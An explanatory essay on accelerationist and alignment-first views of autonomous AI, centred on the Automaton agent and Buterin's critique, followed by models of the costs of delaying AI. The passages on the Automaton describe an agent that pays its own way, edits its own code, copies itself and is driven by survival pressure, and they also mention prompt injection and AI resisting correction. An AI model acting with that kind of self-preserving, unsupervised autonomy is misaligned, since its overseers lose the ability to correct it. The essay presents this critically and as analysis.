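# Accelerationist and Alignment-First Positions on Deploying Autonomous AI

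## What do the two sides disagree about?

An autonomous AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world without a person approving each step. It may write and run software, send messages, rent computers or make trades. The people who build these agents, invest in them or study their risks disagree about when to release them. Accelerationists hold that developers should build and release AI as fast as possible and correct errors afterwards. Those who take the alignment-first position want developers to ensure, before wide release, that the system aims at what people intend and that people can still correct it if it doesn't. Among those in between, some would release early but in small steps, some would slow development without stopping it, and some care less about the pace than about which kinds of AI are developed first.

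The two sides were arguing before autonomous AI agents existed. In February 2026 they got a real example to argue about, when a developer published an agent meant to run without any human. A co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain on which the agent keeps its money, publicly told the developer that he was making a mistake.

### How the Automaton works

On 17 February 2026 the entrepreneur Sigil Wen announced on X that he had made the first AI able to cover its own costs, improve itself and copy itself "without a human". He called it the Automaton and published an accompanying essay about what he called Web 4.0. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes the essay's main forecast that AI agents will soon make up most of the internet's users and outnumber humans "by orders of magnitude". In this forecast, some agents will act for a person,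 while others, the automatons, will act entirely on their own.

In an interview two days after the launch, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen argued that models were already clever enough but lacked permission to act on their own. He complained that a human had to hand over a password, sign in or authorise a payment whenever the work involved the outside world. For example, a model could write a website but could not rent a server to host it.

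Conway Research's *Automaton*, the description published with the open-source code, explains how the agent starts and runs. A person installs the program and supplies a name, the creator's address and a first instruction, called the "genesis prompt". The program generates an Ethereum wallet, which lets it hold and send digital money without a bank's consent, and uses the same cryptographic key to sign in to services. It then runs in a loop. At each turn, a language model receives the agent's identity, credit balance and history so far, chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and gets the result back. The tools include a Linux machine, a command line, domain registration and blockchain transactions. A background process called the heartbeat checks the balance on a schedule, even while the main loop sleeps.

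The agent makes payments using x402, a standard from the crypto exchange Coinbase. The standard is built on 402, "payment required", a web status code from the 1990s that had hardly ever been used. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes how a payment works. When the agent requests something from a server, the server responds with code 402 and a request for payment. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The server checks the payment and delivers what the agent requested. Nobody has to open an account or show identification. Wen's own marketplace, Conway Cloud, sells servers and model access this way.

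The agent has to earn what it spends, and its behaviour changes with its balance in four tiers. While credit is ample, it runs on a frontier model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. In the critical tier, it uses the model as little as possible and is, in Conway Research's phrase, "seeking any path to revenue". When the balance reaches zero, the program stops. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, pointed out that agent wallets, the heartbeat and x402 all existed already. Wen combined them around the rule that the agent must earn or stop, which makes survival the design goal instead of completing a task.

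Two further abilities set the Automaton apart from an ordinary assistant that can spend money. It can edit its own source code and install new tools while it runs. If it prospers, it can also copy itself by renting a new machine, putting money in a new wallet, and writing a genesis prompt for the child agent. The child then runs on its own and must earn enough to cover its running costs. Parent and child can exchange messages, and the software records which agent created which, but Conway Research leaves the survival of each lineage to "selection pressure".

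Wen added safeguards. The software logs every change the agent makes to itself, limits how often it may make them, and bars it from editing a short constitution that passes to every child agent. The constitution has three laws, ranked by priority. The agent must never harm or deceive a human, even to survive; it must earn its keep by honest work; and it must not misrepresent what it is or does, though it need not obey strangers. Its creator may audit everything. Locking the file keeps the text unchanged but does not guarantee that a language model will follow it, and the pressure to break the laws will be greatest when the agent's balance nears zero and it is looking for any way to earn money. Wu Shuo Blockchain similarly argued that only an outside audit could establish whether the log and the rate limits withstand attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions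 in text that the agent will read.

Wen also made a safety argument. According to TBPN Digest, he accepted that agents might waste users' money or game online platforms, but he thought it better for this to happen in the open, where a community could watch, than privately inside a company. He said that thousands of agents were running by then.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin answered on 19 February in a post that began, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces the text, in which he made four points.

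Vitalik Buterin's first objection concerned what he called the feedback distance between humans and AIs, meaning how long and indirect the path is from an AI's action to a human's correction of it. The distance is short for a coding assistant that shows each change to a programmer before saving it, because the programmer can reject a mistake within seconds. It is longer for an Automaton that sells a service badly. A customer may notice and stop paying, the balance falls over some days, and the model tries something else. The creator can follow this in the log, but may not look. If the agent has meanwhile funded a child agent, correction is even less direct, because the child has its own wallet and instructions. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains the worry that the longer this loop grows, the more likely the system is to get very good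 at something nobody wanted.

Wen's design does use payment as a feedback signal, and Buterin's second point concerns how good that signal is. He wrote that a long feedback distance today means "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people" (slop is low-value machine-made content). An agent that must cover next week's server bill will tend to produce whatever sells quickly, which may have little to do with what its customers would want on reflection. This complaint is about waste, but Buterin added that once AI becomes powerful enough to be truly dangerous, the same design means "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome".

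His third point was that the Automaton is not sovereign at all, since its intelligence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. By ignoring this, he wrote, Wen was spreading the idea that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored", which is the way of thinking Ethereum exists to fight. This charge is in some tension with the worry about feedback distance, because OpenAI can shut off an agent that relies on its models. If Wen met the objection by moving his agents to a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, on machines the agents rent for themselves, they would be more sovereign but harder for anybody to correct. Buterin's two complaints are consistent only if the power to correct agents should lie with people in general, rather than with the agents or a couple of companies. He does believe this, but it is a further and demanding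 claim.

The last point is central to the wider dispute. Buterin granted that the exponential, the compounding growth of AI capabilities, will happen whatever any individual does. He therefore wrote that "this era's primary task is NOT to make the exponential happen even faster", but to choose its direction and avoid "undesirable attractors", conditions that a society enters easily and leaves with difficulty. According to CryptoRank, he had drawn the same contrast in January 2025, writing that AI done wrong makes new forms of self-replicating life, while AI done right makes "mecha suits for the human mind", machines that a person wears and steers.

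Nader Dabit, a software executive, disagreed with Buterin, replying that crypto had always advanced through people who released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. Christopher, who covers the field for the publication Bankless, thought both men had a point and wanted more experiments of this kind in controlled settings.

### Speed, direction and the words around them

Both camps use a handful of words loosely, and some of the disagreement disappears once the words are fixed.

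Speed is how fast AI capabilities grow and how soon developers release them. Direction covers which systems people build, what those systems aim at, and who can correct them. Buterin's post is mostly about who can correct them. An engineer who chooses vaccine design over targeting software is also choosing a direction, before any question about the system's behaviour comes up.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers, its users and the people it affects intend. These three groups can want different things. An Automaton's creator wants revenue, the customer wants a working service, and a stranger who receives the agent's advertising may want neither. An agent can therefore do exactly what its owner wants and still be poorly aligned.

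Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's approval. A chatbot that only answers questions has almost none, and an agent that drafts an order and waits for a person to approve it has some. The Automaton has nearly full autonomy, but its creator can use a command-line tool to check its status, read its logs and add funds, and whoever owns the machine it runs on can end the process. Autonomy and alignment vary independently. Poor alignment can do more harm in an agent with a wallet, which can spend money without approval, than in a chatbot, whose bad answers a sensible reader may ignore.

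Deployment means putting a system to work on real tasks, including inside the developer's own company. Release is narrower and means giving outsiders access. A developer can later withdraw a model it releases through its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights.

### Three decisions that people confuse

Advice to "slow down" or "ship it" may concern any of three decisions: how fast to build more capable systems, when to release them, and how much autonomy to grant them. Developers can and do make these decisions separately. OpenAI built its GPT-4 model quickly but held it back for about seven months, finishing training in August 2022 and releasing it in March 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, early but limited its autonomy by training it to ask the user before placing an order.

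Wen's dispute with Buterin is an even clearer case, because it is almost entirely about autonomy. Wen trained no frontier model. The Automaton runs on models from companies that had already decided how fast to build them and when to sell access, and Wen removed the remaining human approvals. Buterin's objection to the Automaton does not depend on his views about the pace of AI research.

Keeping the decisions separate matters because people often use an argument for boldness on one to support boldness on another. If faster AI research would bring a cure for some disease forward by three years, that is a reason to build the system quickly and get it to medical researchers quickly, but not to give an agent a bank account. Arguments for caution can be misapplied in the same way. A record of agents misusing bank accounts would be evidence against unsupervised spending, but it would not by itself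 show that nobody should train the next model.

The decisions affect one another. Revenue from released products pays for training. A developer can also set AI agents to work on its own research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. A company that keeps its best model from the public but lets it run experiments unsupervised in-house is being cautious about release and bold about autonomy, and that autonomy helps it build faster. Outsiders who watch only its product launches would misjudge how cautious it is.

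### Who holds which position

The most uncompromising case for speed comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts. The name combines accelerationism, a strand of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, with a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. The best-known e/acc account, Beff Jezos, belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and who founded the chip company Extropic. *Forbes* identified him as the account's owner in December 2023. Verdon and a co-author who went by bayeslord set out the movement's tenets in the summer of 2022. They used thermodynamics to argue that the universe favours growth in intelligence, and said they had no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier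 of that intelligence. When Verdon debated Buterin in March 2026, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarised the e/acc view as "go faster, progress is the only path forward".

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives similar advice but argues from economics. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, argues that technology is the chief source of growth, that free markets are the best way to organise it, and that sellers who fail to please buyers have to change or leave the market. Wen later wrote that last rule into software almost word for word. Andreessen also wrote that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been delayed, a form of murder. His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and the idea of existential risk.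 Much of his argument depends on a claim, quoted by CryptoSlate, that "the economy can only run on money or force". He thinks force has failed, which leaves money to run the economy. In an essay a few months earlier, he had described AI as something people own and control like any other technology, so in his view owners and customers should decide how much autonomy to allow.

OpenAI favours iterative deployment, which means releasing stronger systems in steps and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained why in "Planning for AGI and Beyond" in February 2023. He wanted to introduce society gradually to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He also wrote that if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous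 deployment.

Buterin published his programme, d/acc, in November 2023, partly in answer to Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and the programme aims to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power ahead of those that endanger people and concentrate it. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but rejects the idea that the pursuit of profit will produce the right kinds. His position on pace is moderate. According to Coinlive, he said in the debate with Verdon that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, and that a four-year delay would be worth it but a four-hundred-year delay would not. He reportedly also doubted whether humanity could choose the eight-year path at all.

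Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safeguards keep up. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban on work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at practically everything. They want a ban because they expect such a system, if built with anything like present methods, to kill everyone.

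| Position | Holder | How fast to build | When to release | How much autonomy to grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | Guillaume Verdon | As fast as possible | Early, and into many hands | No limit in principle |
| Market-led release | Marc Andreessen | As fast as firms are able | When a firm judges it ready to sell | Whatever owners and customers choose |
| Iterative deployment | OpenAI | Fast, with more caution as systems grow stronger | Early and in steps | More at each step, as experience allows |
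| d/acc | Vitalik Buterin | Defensive technology first; AGI a few years later if possible | Openly, where that spreads power and aids defence | Little; people stay close to the controls |
| Pacing | Dario Amodei | Slower than developers could go, without a halt | When safeguards have caught up | Within human oversight |
| Pause or ban | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Stop work towards superintelligence, by treaty | Not before researchers know how to align it | None for such a system |

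The positions in these rows differ on more than speed, despite what the labels suggest. OpenAI wants early release because it expects to learn from it what to fix, while Verdon wants it because he wants power over AI spread widely. Buterin and Amodei would both accept some delay, but Buterin distrusts any arrangement that leaves frontier AI in the hands of a few companies, including the one Amodei runs.

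### Which mistakes can wait

Hardly anyone in the table denies that speed and direction both matter. Wen wanted agents released on the internet immediately but still wrote a constitution for them. Andreessen believes that buyers do the steering. Buterin rules out the four-hundred-year delay, and Yudkowsky has long written that an aligned superintelligence would be worth having. Verdon comes closest to an exception because he thinks growth largely sets its own direction. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), which introduced a rebroadcast of his debate with Buterin, described the question as whether AI progress "can or should be steered". Someone who thinks it can't be steered may still care where it leads.

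The two sides disagree about which kinds of mistakes can be repaired later. Accelerationists think lost time cannot be recovered. A patient who dies in 2027 gains nothing from a treatment that arrives in 2031, and a country that falls behind may never catch up. They see faults in a released product as more manageable, because customers leave, competitors offer something better, victims sue, and engineers ship a fix. They therefore favor releasing systems early and expect many small repairs to keep development on course.

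People on the alignment-first side reply that a delay of a few years would be harmful, but most of the benefits would still arrive afterward. They argue that a powerful system with the wrong aims, if it were widely copied and able to resist correction, might leave nobody able to fix it. At the extreme, the result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

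Both claims can be true. The patient's death and the catastrophe are both irreversible, and someone who takes both seriously has to ask how likely and how large each one is, and for what sort of system. Nobody thinks a faulty travel-booking agent threatens humanity. Buterin's post distinguishes between the slop that a long feedback distance produces "today" and the irreversible outcome it risks once AI is strong enough. Someone could agree with everything he wrote about the agents of February 2026 and still release the next one, believing that AI that strong is far off or that there will be plenty of warning before it arrives.

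## What does a delay cost, and who bears the cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Heart disease, cancer and infections kill most of them, and better medicine might have saved many. Accelerationists base their strongest moral argument on these deaths. If advanced AI would eventually cure most of what kills people, then delaying it by a year means that some people die who would otherwise have lived, even though nobody can say which people. Someone can reject Marc Andreessen's description of this as murder and still count the deaths as a harm of delay. Accelerationists see AI as something like a vaccine against nearly everything, and a health ministry that withheld a working vaccine for a year would be responsible for the people who died in the meantime.

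### The break-even for people alive today

Suppose, to begin with, that only people now alive matter and that every death counts the same. Delaying AI by a year then has two effects. Some people die whom AI would have saved, and the chance that AI kills everyone may fall, because researchers get another year to make it safe. Call the share of a year's deaths that AI would have prevented s, and call the fall in the probability of everyone's death Δp. The delay costs 62 million × s lives and saves, on average, 8.2 billion × Δp lives. It is worth it if

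Δp > s × (62 million ÷ 8.2 billion) ≈ s × 0.76 percentage points.

A one-year delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.2%, if AI would have prevented every death that year, or by more than 0.076 points if it would have prevented a tenth of them. The required reduction grows roughly in proportion to the length of the delay, so a ten-year pause has to cut the risk by about 7.6 points if AI would have prevented every death in that time.

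Whether that is a high bar depends on how much risk there is to remove, so two people who agree on the value of a life can still disagree about the delay. When s is 1, someone who puts the total risk at half a percent can't justify even a one-year delay, because removing all of the risk would still fall short of the bar. Someone who puts it at 20% only has to believe that a year of safety work would remove about a twenty-sixth of it.

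This calculation leaves out age. Most people who die in a given year are old, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Suppose AI cures diseases one at a time, and each person it saves gains ten years. A year's delay then loses 620 million years of life. Killing everyone, at about 40 remaining years each, loses 328 billion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.19 percentage points. But if AI stops ageing, an 80-year-old and a child would lose equally long futures, and the break-even reduction goes back up to 0.76 points. On these numbers, the accelerationist case is four times as strong if AI stops ageing as it is if AI only cures diseases one at a time.

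It also assumes that people who survive the delay lose nothing. Someone in chronic pain or deep poverty loses a year of relief even if she survives, which is a reason to set the bar higher. Uneven access is a reason to set it lower, because people may not receive the treatments that AI makes possible. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Existing medicine doesn't reach these children, and better medicine might not either. The formula should use the share of deaths that AI would actually have prevented, which may be far below the share it could prevent in principle.

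### Bostrom's heart patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out a much fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many readers that AI could end humanity, and some of them were surprised when he concluded that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He adopts a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. On that view, he argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for severe heart disease than Russian roulette, because the patient who refuses the operation also dies, only later.

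His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%.

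The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The model also values the 50th year of life and the 1,350th equally, and Bostrom concedes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He uses the 97% to show that refusing superintelligence has a downside, then turns to the more realistic choice of when to launch.

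In the timing model, safety work shrinks the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Expected life-years are highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the hazard rates (the probability per year of dying, given survival so far) before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch point is about 19%. The best delay is then eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. The best delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

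There is a problem with m₀. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, one divided by the 40 remaining years. Applied to 8.2 billion people, that means 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number who really die. The gap arises because a constant rate makes a ten-year-old as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. The simplification does little harm when the choice is between launching now and never launching. When the choice is between launching now and launching in three years, it makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it is. Putting the actual death rate into the same formula gives longer delays:

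| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | Best delay at the actual 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the longer waits, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Adjusting for this reduces the 11 years to roughly ten. Ten years is still a very different recommendation from eight months, and it comes from a calculation that considers only the interests of people alive today.

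In Bostrom's analysis, discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait, because the centuries after a successful launch then count for less. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to a little over two and a half years. Risk aversion also lengthens it. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it, but once the future is good enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the wait, because surviving to see that future matters most.

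The most practically important refinement is to distinguish delay before AGI exists from delay afterward. Before AGI, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects rapid safety progress for perhaps a year or so before returns diminish. A month of delay during that period would improve safety more than a month of delay now. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. The whole plan depends on somebody being able and willing to pause at the most profitable moment.

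### Who wants to hurry

No single launch date suits everyone. A healthy 25-year-old in Denmark can wait 20 years for safer AI at little personal risk, but an 85-year-old or a young man with motor neurone disease cannot. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds. Prioritarianism, the view that policy should give extra weight to the worst off, would make the best date earlier still.

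One could object that someone who has reached 70 has had a full life and would gain little from further years, so priority should go to the young, who have the most to fear from a reckless launch. Bostrom rejects this argument. He thinks late years seem less valuable because they often bring illness and loneliness, which the technology would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

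Most of the people who will choose the date run companies and governments and are neither very old nor destitute. Their interests may also differ from everyone else's in another way. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who care only about their own survival should accept considerably more. Someone who expects to die in 30 years without AI has a personal reason to take chances with a future he wouldn't otherwise see. A founder also stands to gain profit and fame from an early launch, while sharing the risk with eight billion people who had no say.

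Critics doubted that calculations like Bostrom's should guide anyone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor as a general endorsement of acceleration, even though the arithmetic assumes away nearly every moral and practical difficulty. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but that it might deserve some weight within a more complicated view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

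### Growth loses its value faster than life does

The economist Charles Jones published a related model in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). Each year that a society runs AI, it gets 10% richer, but there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. The society has to decide when to switch AI off and keep what it has gained.

Jones values a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 0.10 of a year's consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing a year of life, an expected loss of 0.06. The gain is larger, so society should keep using AI. But as people grow richer, another 10% means less to them and staying alive means more. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

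How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (economists call this logarithmic utility), society runs AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off towards a ceiling, as it does when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, after taking a total extinction risk of about 4%. At a risk of 2% a year, society should never start in either case, because the stopping point falls to five and people are already at six.

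Economists have little evidence on how people value incomes 55 times higher than today's, so the choice of curve is close to guesswork, yet it moves the acceptable risk from 4% to 33%. Bostrom observes in his survey of earlier work that Jones's planner will tolerate far more cumulative risk if AI can also reduce mortality. With the levelling-off curve, halving the death rate raises the acceptable one-off risk from a few percent to about a quarter. Extra wealth adds less and less to a person's life, but a second healthy decade may be worth as much as the first. Anyone defending large risks therefore has to defend the claim that AI will lengthen lives, unless people's appetite for wealth is nearly unlimited.

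### Counting people who do not exist yet

None of this gives any weight to people born later. Bostrom wrote in a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also meant to analyse their interests, but had set that work aside and it "might never get done". He had made the best-known argument on the subject more than twenty years earlier.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. Our local group of galaxy clusters, the Virgo Supercluster, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be nearer 10²⁹ lives per second. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, whenever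 and wherever it occurs, would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian of this kind should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody can change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. Losing ten years out of a billion is a loss of one part in a hundred million, whereas extinction loses everything. For a billion-year future, one percentage point of existential risk is therefore as bad as ten million years of delay, which is 1% of the whole. The comparison depends on how long the future lasts and hardly at all on how large it is, because a larger future makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion.

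The same paper anticipates his later one. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people can't ignore speed, since those people must live long enough to enjoy what advanced technology brings. Such a person has to balance the risk of those people dying of old age against the risk of them all dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom's advice about pace differs between the two papers because he counts different people in each, and he has not said how to weigh the two counts.

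According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from humanity expanding late, but writers now mostly use it for the loss if humanity never expands at all.

### Arriving sooner and arriving somewhere better

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead distinguished actions that speed up development, so that the world reaches each stage earlier, from actions that change its trajectory, so that the world is better or worse at each later time, perhaps permanently. Bostrom's argument depends on this distinction. Avoiding extinction is the most dramatic trajectory change, but a lasting improvement in political institutions or in how people treat animals would also count. Beckstead argued that someone who cares about the very long run should focus mainly on trajectory changes.

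The philosopher Toby Ord described the idea using a curve that shows how good the world is in each year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. In an invented example, the world is worth 1 unit this year, climbs to 100 units a year over the next century, stays there, and ends after a million years. The total is close to 100 million units.

If all progress came a year earlier and humanity's end date stayed the same, humanity would lose one year at today's level of 1 and gain one at the final level of 100, for a net gain of 99 units. Raising the final level by 1%, from 100 to 101, would add about a million units, and so would cutting extinction risk by one percentage point. In this example, either improvement is worth about ten thousand times as much as bringing progress forward by a year.

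In "On the Value of Advancing Progress", Ord pointed out that even the 99 units depend on what brings the story to an end. An asteroid keeps its own timetable whatever humanity does. But if humanity ends through some technology of its own making, then reaching every stage a year earlier may mean reaching the last one a year earlier too. The whole curve slides left, end included, and humanity gains nothing at the far end to make up for the year it skipped. The profit of 99 becomes a loss of 1. Nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, and Ord concluded that the usual long-run case for advancing progress is unsound until somebody does. He suggested working instead on which kinds of progress come first. (This is before any question of whether haste itself makes a catastrophe more likely.)

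Ord's argument doesn't change the point about the 62 million, because a person saved by earlier medicine gains something real whatever happens in a million years. It does undermine the common accelerationist claim that faster progress must also be best for posterity because its benefits compound forever. If growth ends at the same plateau either way, reaching it a year sooner gains only a year's worth of benefits.

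### Barnett's objection to arguing from the far future

Matthew Barnett, a former AI forecaster at the research group Epoch AI and co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks the long-run argument shouldn't guide policy at all. He observes that experts can't agree on what a housing law will do over 20 years, even with plenty of data. No one would accept a ruinous war just because someone had calculated that its benefits would outweigh its harms over the next billion years. He would therefore judge AI as people judge other policies, by the effects they can foresee with some confidence, which for faster AI include better medicine and greater prosperity for billions of living people.

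Barnett's second argument is specific to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that did so would still exist and might build a civilisation and spread through space. Barnett agrees that this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he denies that it would be an astronomical loss in Bostrom's sense. If he is right, the comparison should exclude the 10²³ future lives and weigh only the living people whom AI might kill against those it might save.

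Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay for a one-point cut. Both judgments are consistent with the break-even figures, since a one-year delay needs a cut of at most 0.76 points and a ten-year delay needs up to 7.6. He estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, but at present death rates the figure would be about 620 million, even if AI could prevent every death. He supports acceleration because he also believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk, since he thinks technologies become safe mainly through use.

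The claim about uncertainty has good answers. The effects of a housing law fade or get lost among other causes, but extinction is permanent. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend giving great weight to the long run, rest much of their case on lasting states like this, which we can predict without forecasting the centuries in between.

Looking just a century ahead is enough to change the result. At roughly 120 million births a year, some 12 billion people will be born in the next century, barring catastrophe. Counting them equally with the living raises the number of lives lost to extinction from 8.2 billion to about 20 billion, and the break-even for a year's delay falls from 0.76 points to about 0.3. This calculation assumes only that people will go on having children. Barnett could reply that people who never exist aren't harmed. That is a respectable position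 in ethics, but it is a claim about who counts, not about the difficulty of prediction.

Barnett's replacement argument rests on too narrow a reading of Bostrom, who counts a risk as existential if it would either destroy intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A civilisation of machines that feel nothing, or that pursue something worthless, would meet the second condition. Barnett thinks it confused to suppose that only biological brains can have experiences that matter. He may be right, but machines that can feel might still live badly, and there would be little reason to expect a good society from an AI that had just killed eight billion people. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns of utilitarians inside AI companies who might go further than Barnett and risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

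Barnett is more convincing when he insists that someone must estimate the quantities. A delay that removes no risk is pure loss, even for a person who gives future generations full weight.

### How much sooner would the cures come?

The break-even also depends on the benefit, and the first large studies of it appeared in 2026. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million anonymised conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

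Saving seven hours frees about a sixth of a 45-hour week, which is a lot for tools this new. But the average covers only those who reported a net saving (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). The researchers also recruited through online panels, which may have drawn too many frequent users (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). Of the scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output.

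The death toll depends more on what happens to the extra ideas. About 41% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, where mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists must make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Hall found nothing like the same acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that robots can so far do mostly just some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder.

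Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with the company's models, supports the same conclusion. The Korean-language summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that gathering data takes up 29% of scientists' research time but under 12% of their sessions with Claude, and that scientists hardly use it for the physical tasks AI is least suited to. In the study's economic model, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and AI that took over every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. The study presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work holds back progress in biology and chemistry, the fields most new medicines depend on.

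*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of the scientists it surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. 72% expected a hypothetical important discovery that would take ten years without AI to come at least three years sooner with it (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). The 250 respondents had applied to OpenAI for expanded access to ChatGPT. Their answers are expectations, and no study has yet measured a discovery arriving three years early.

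Bottlenecks such as clinical trials limit what even a perfect research assistant could do. If a medicine takes 12 years to get from first idea to pharmacy, and seven of those are spent on clinical trials, an AI that finished everything else in an afternoon would bring the medicine five years sooner. Bostrom himself doesn't expect AI that is merely close to AGI to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach people across the world.

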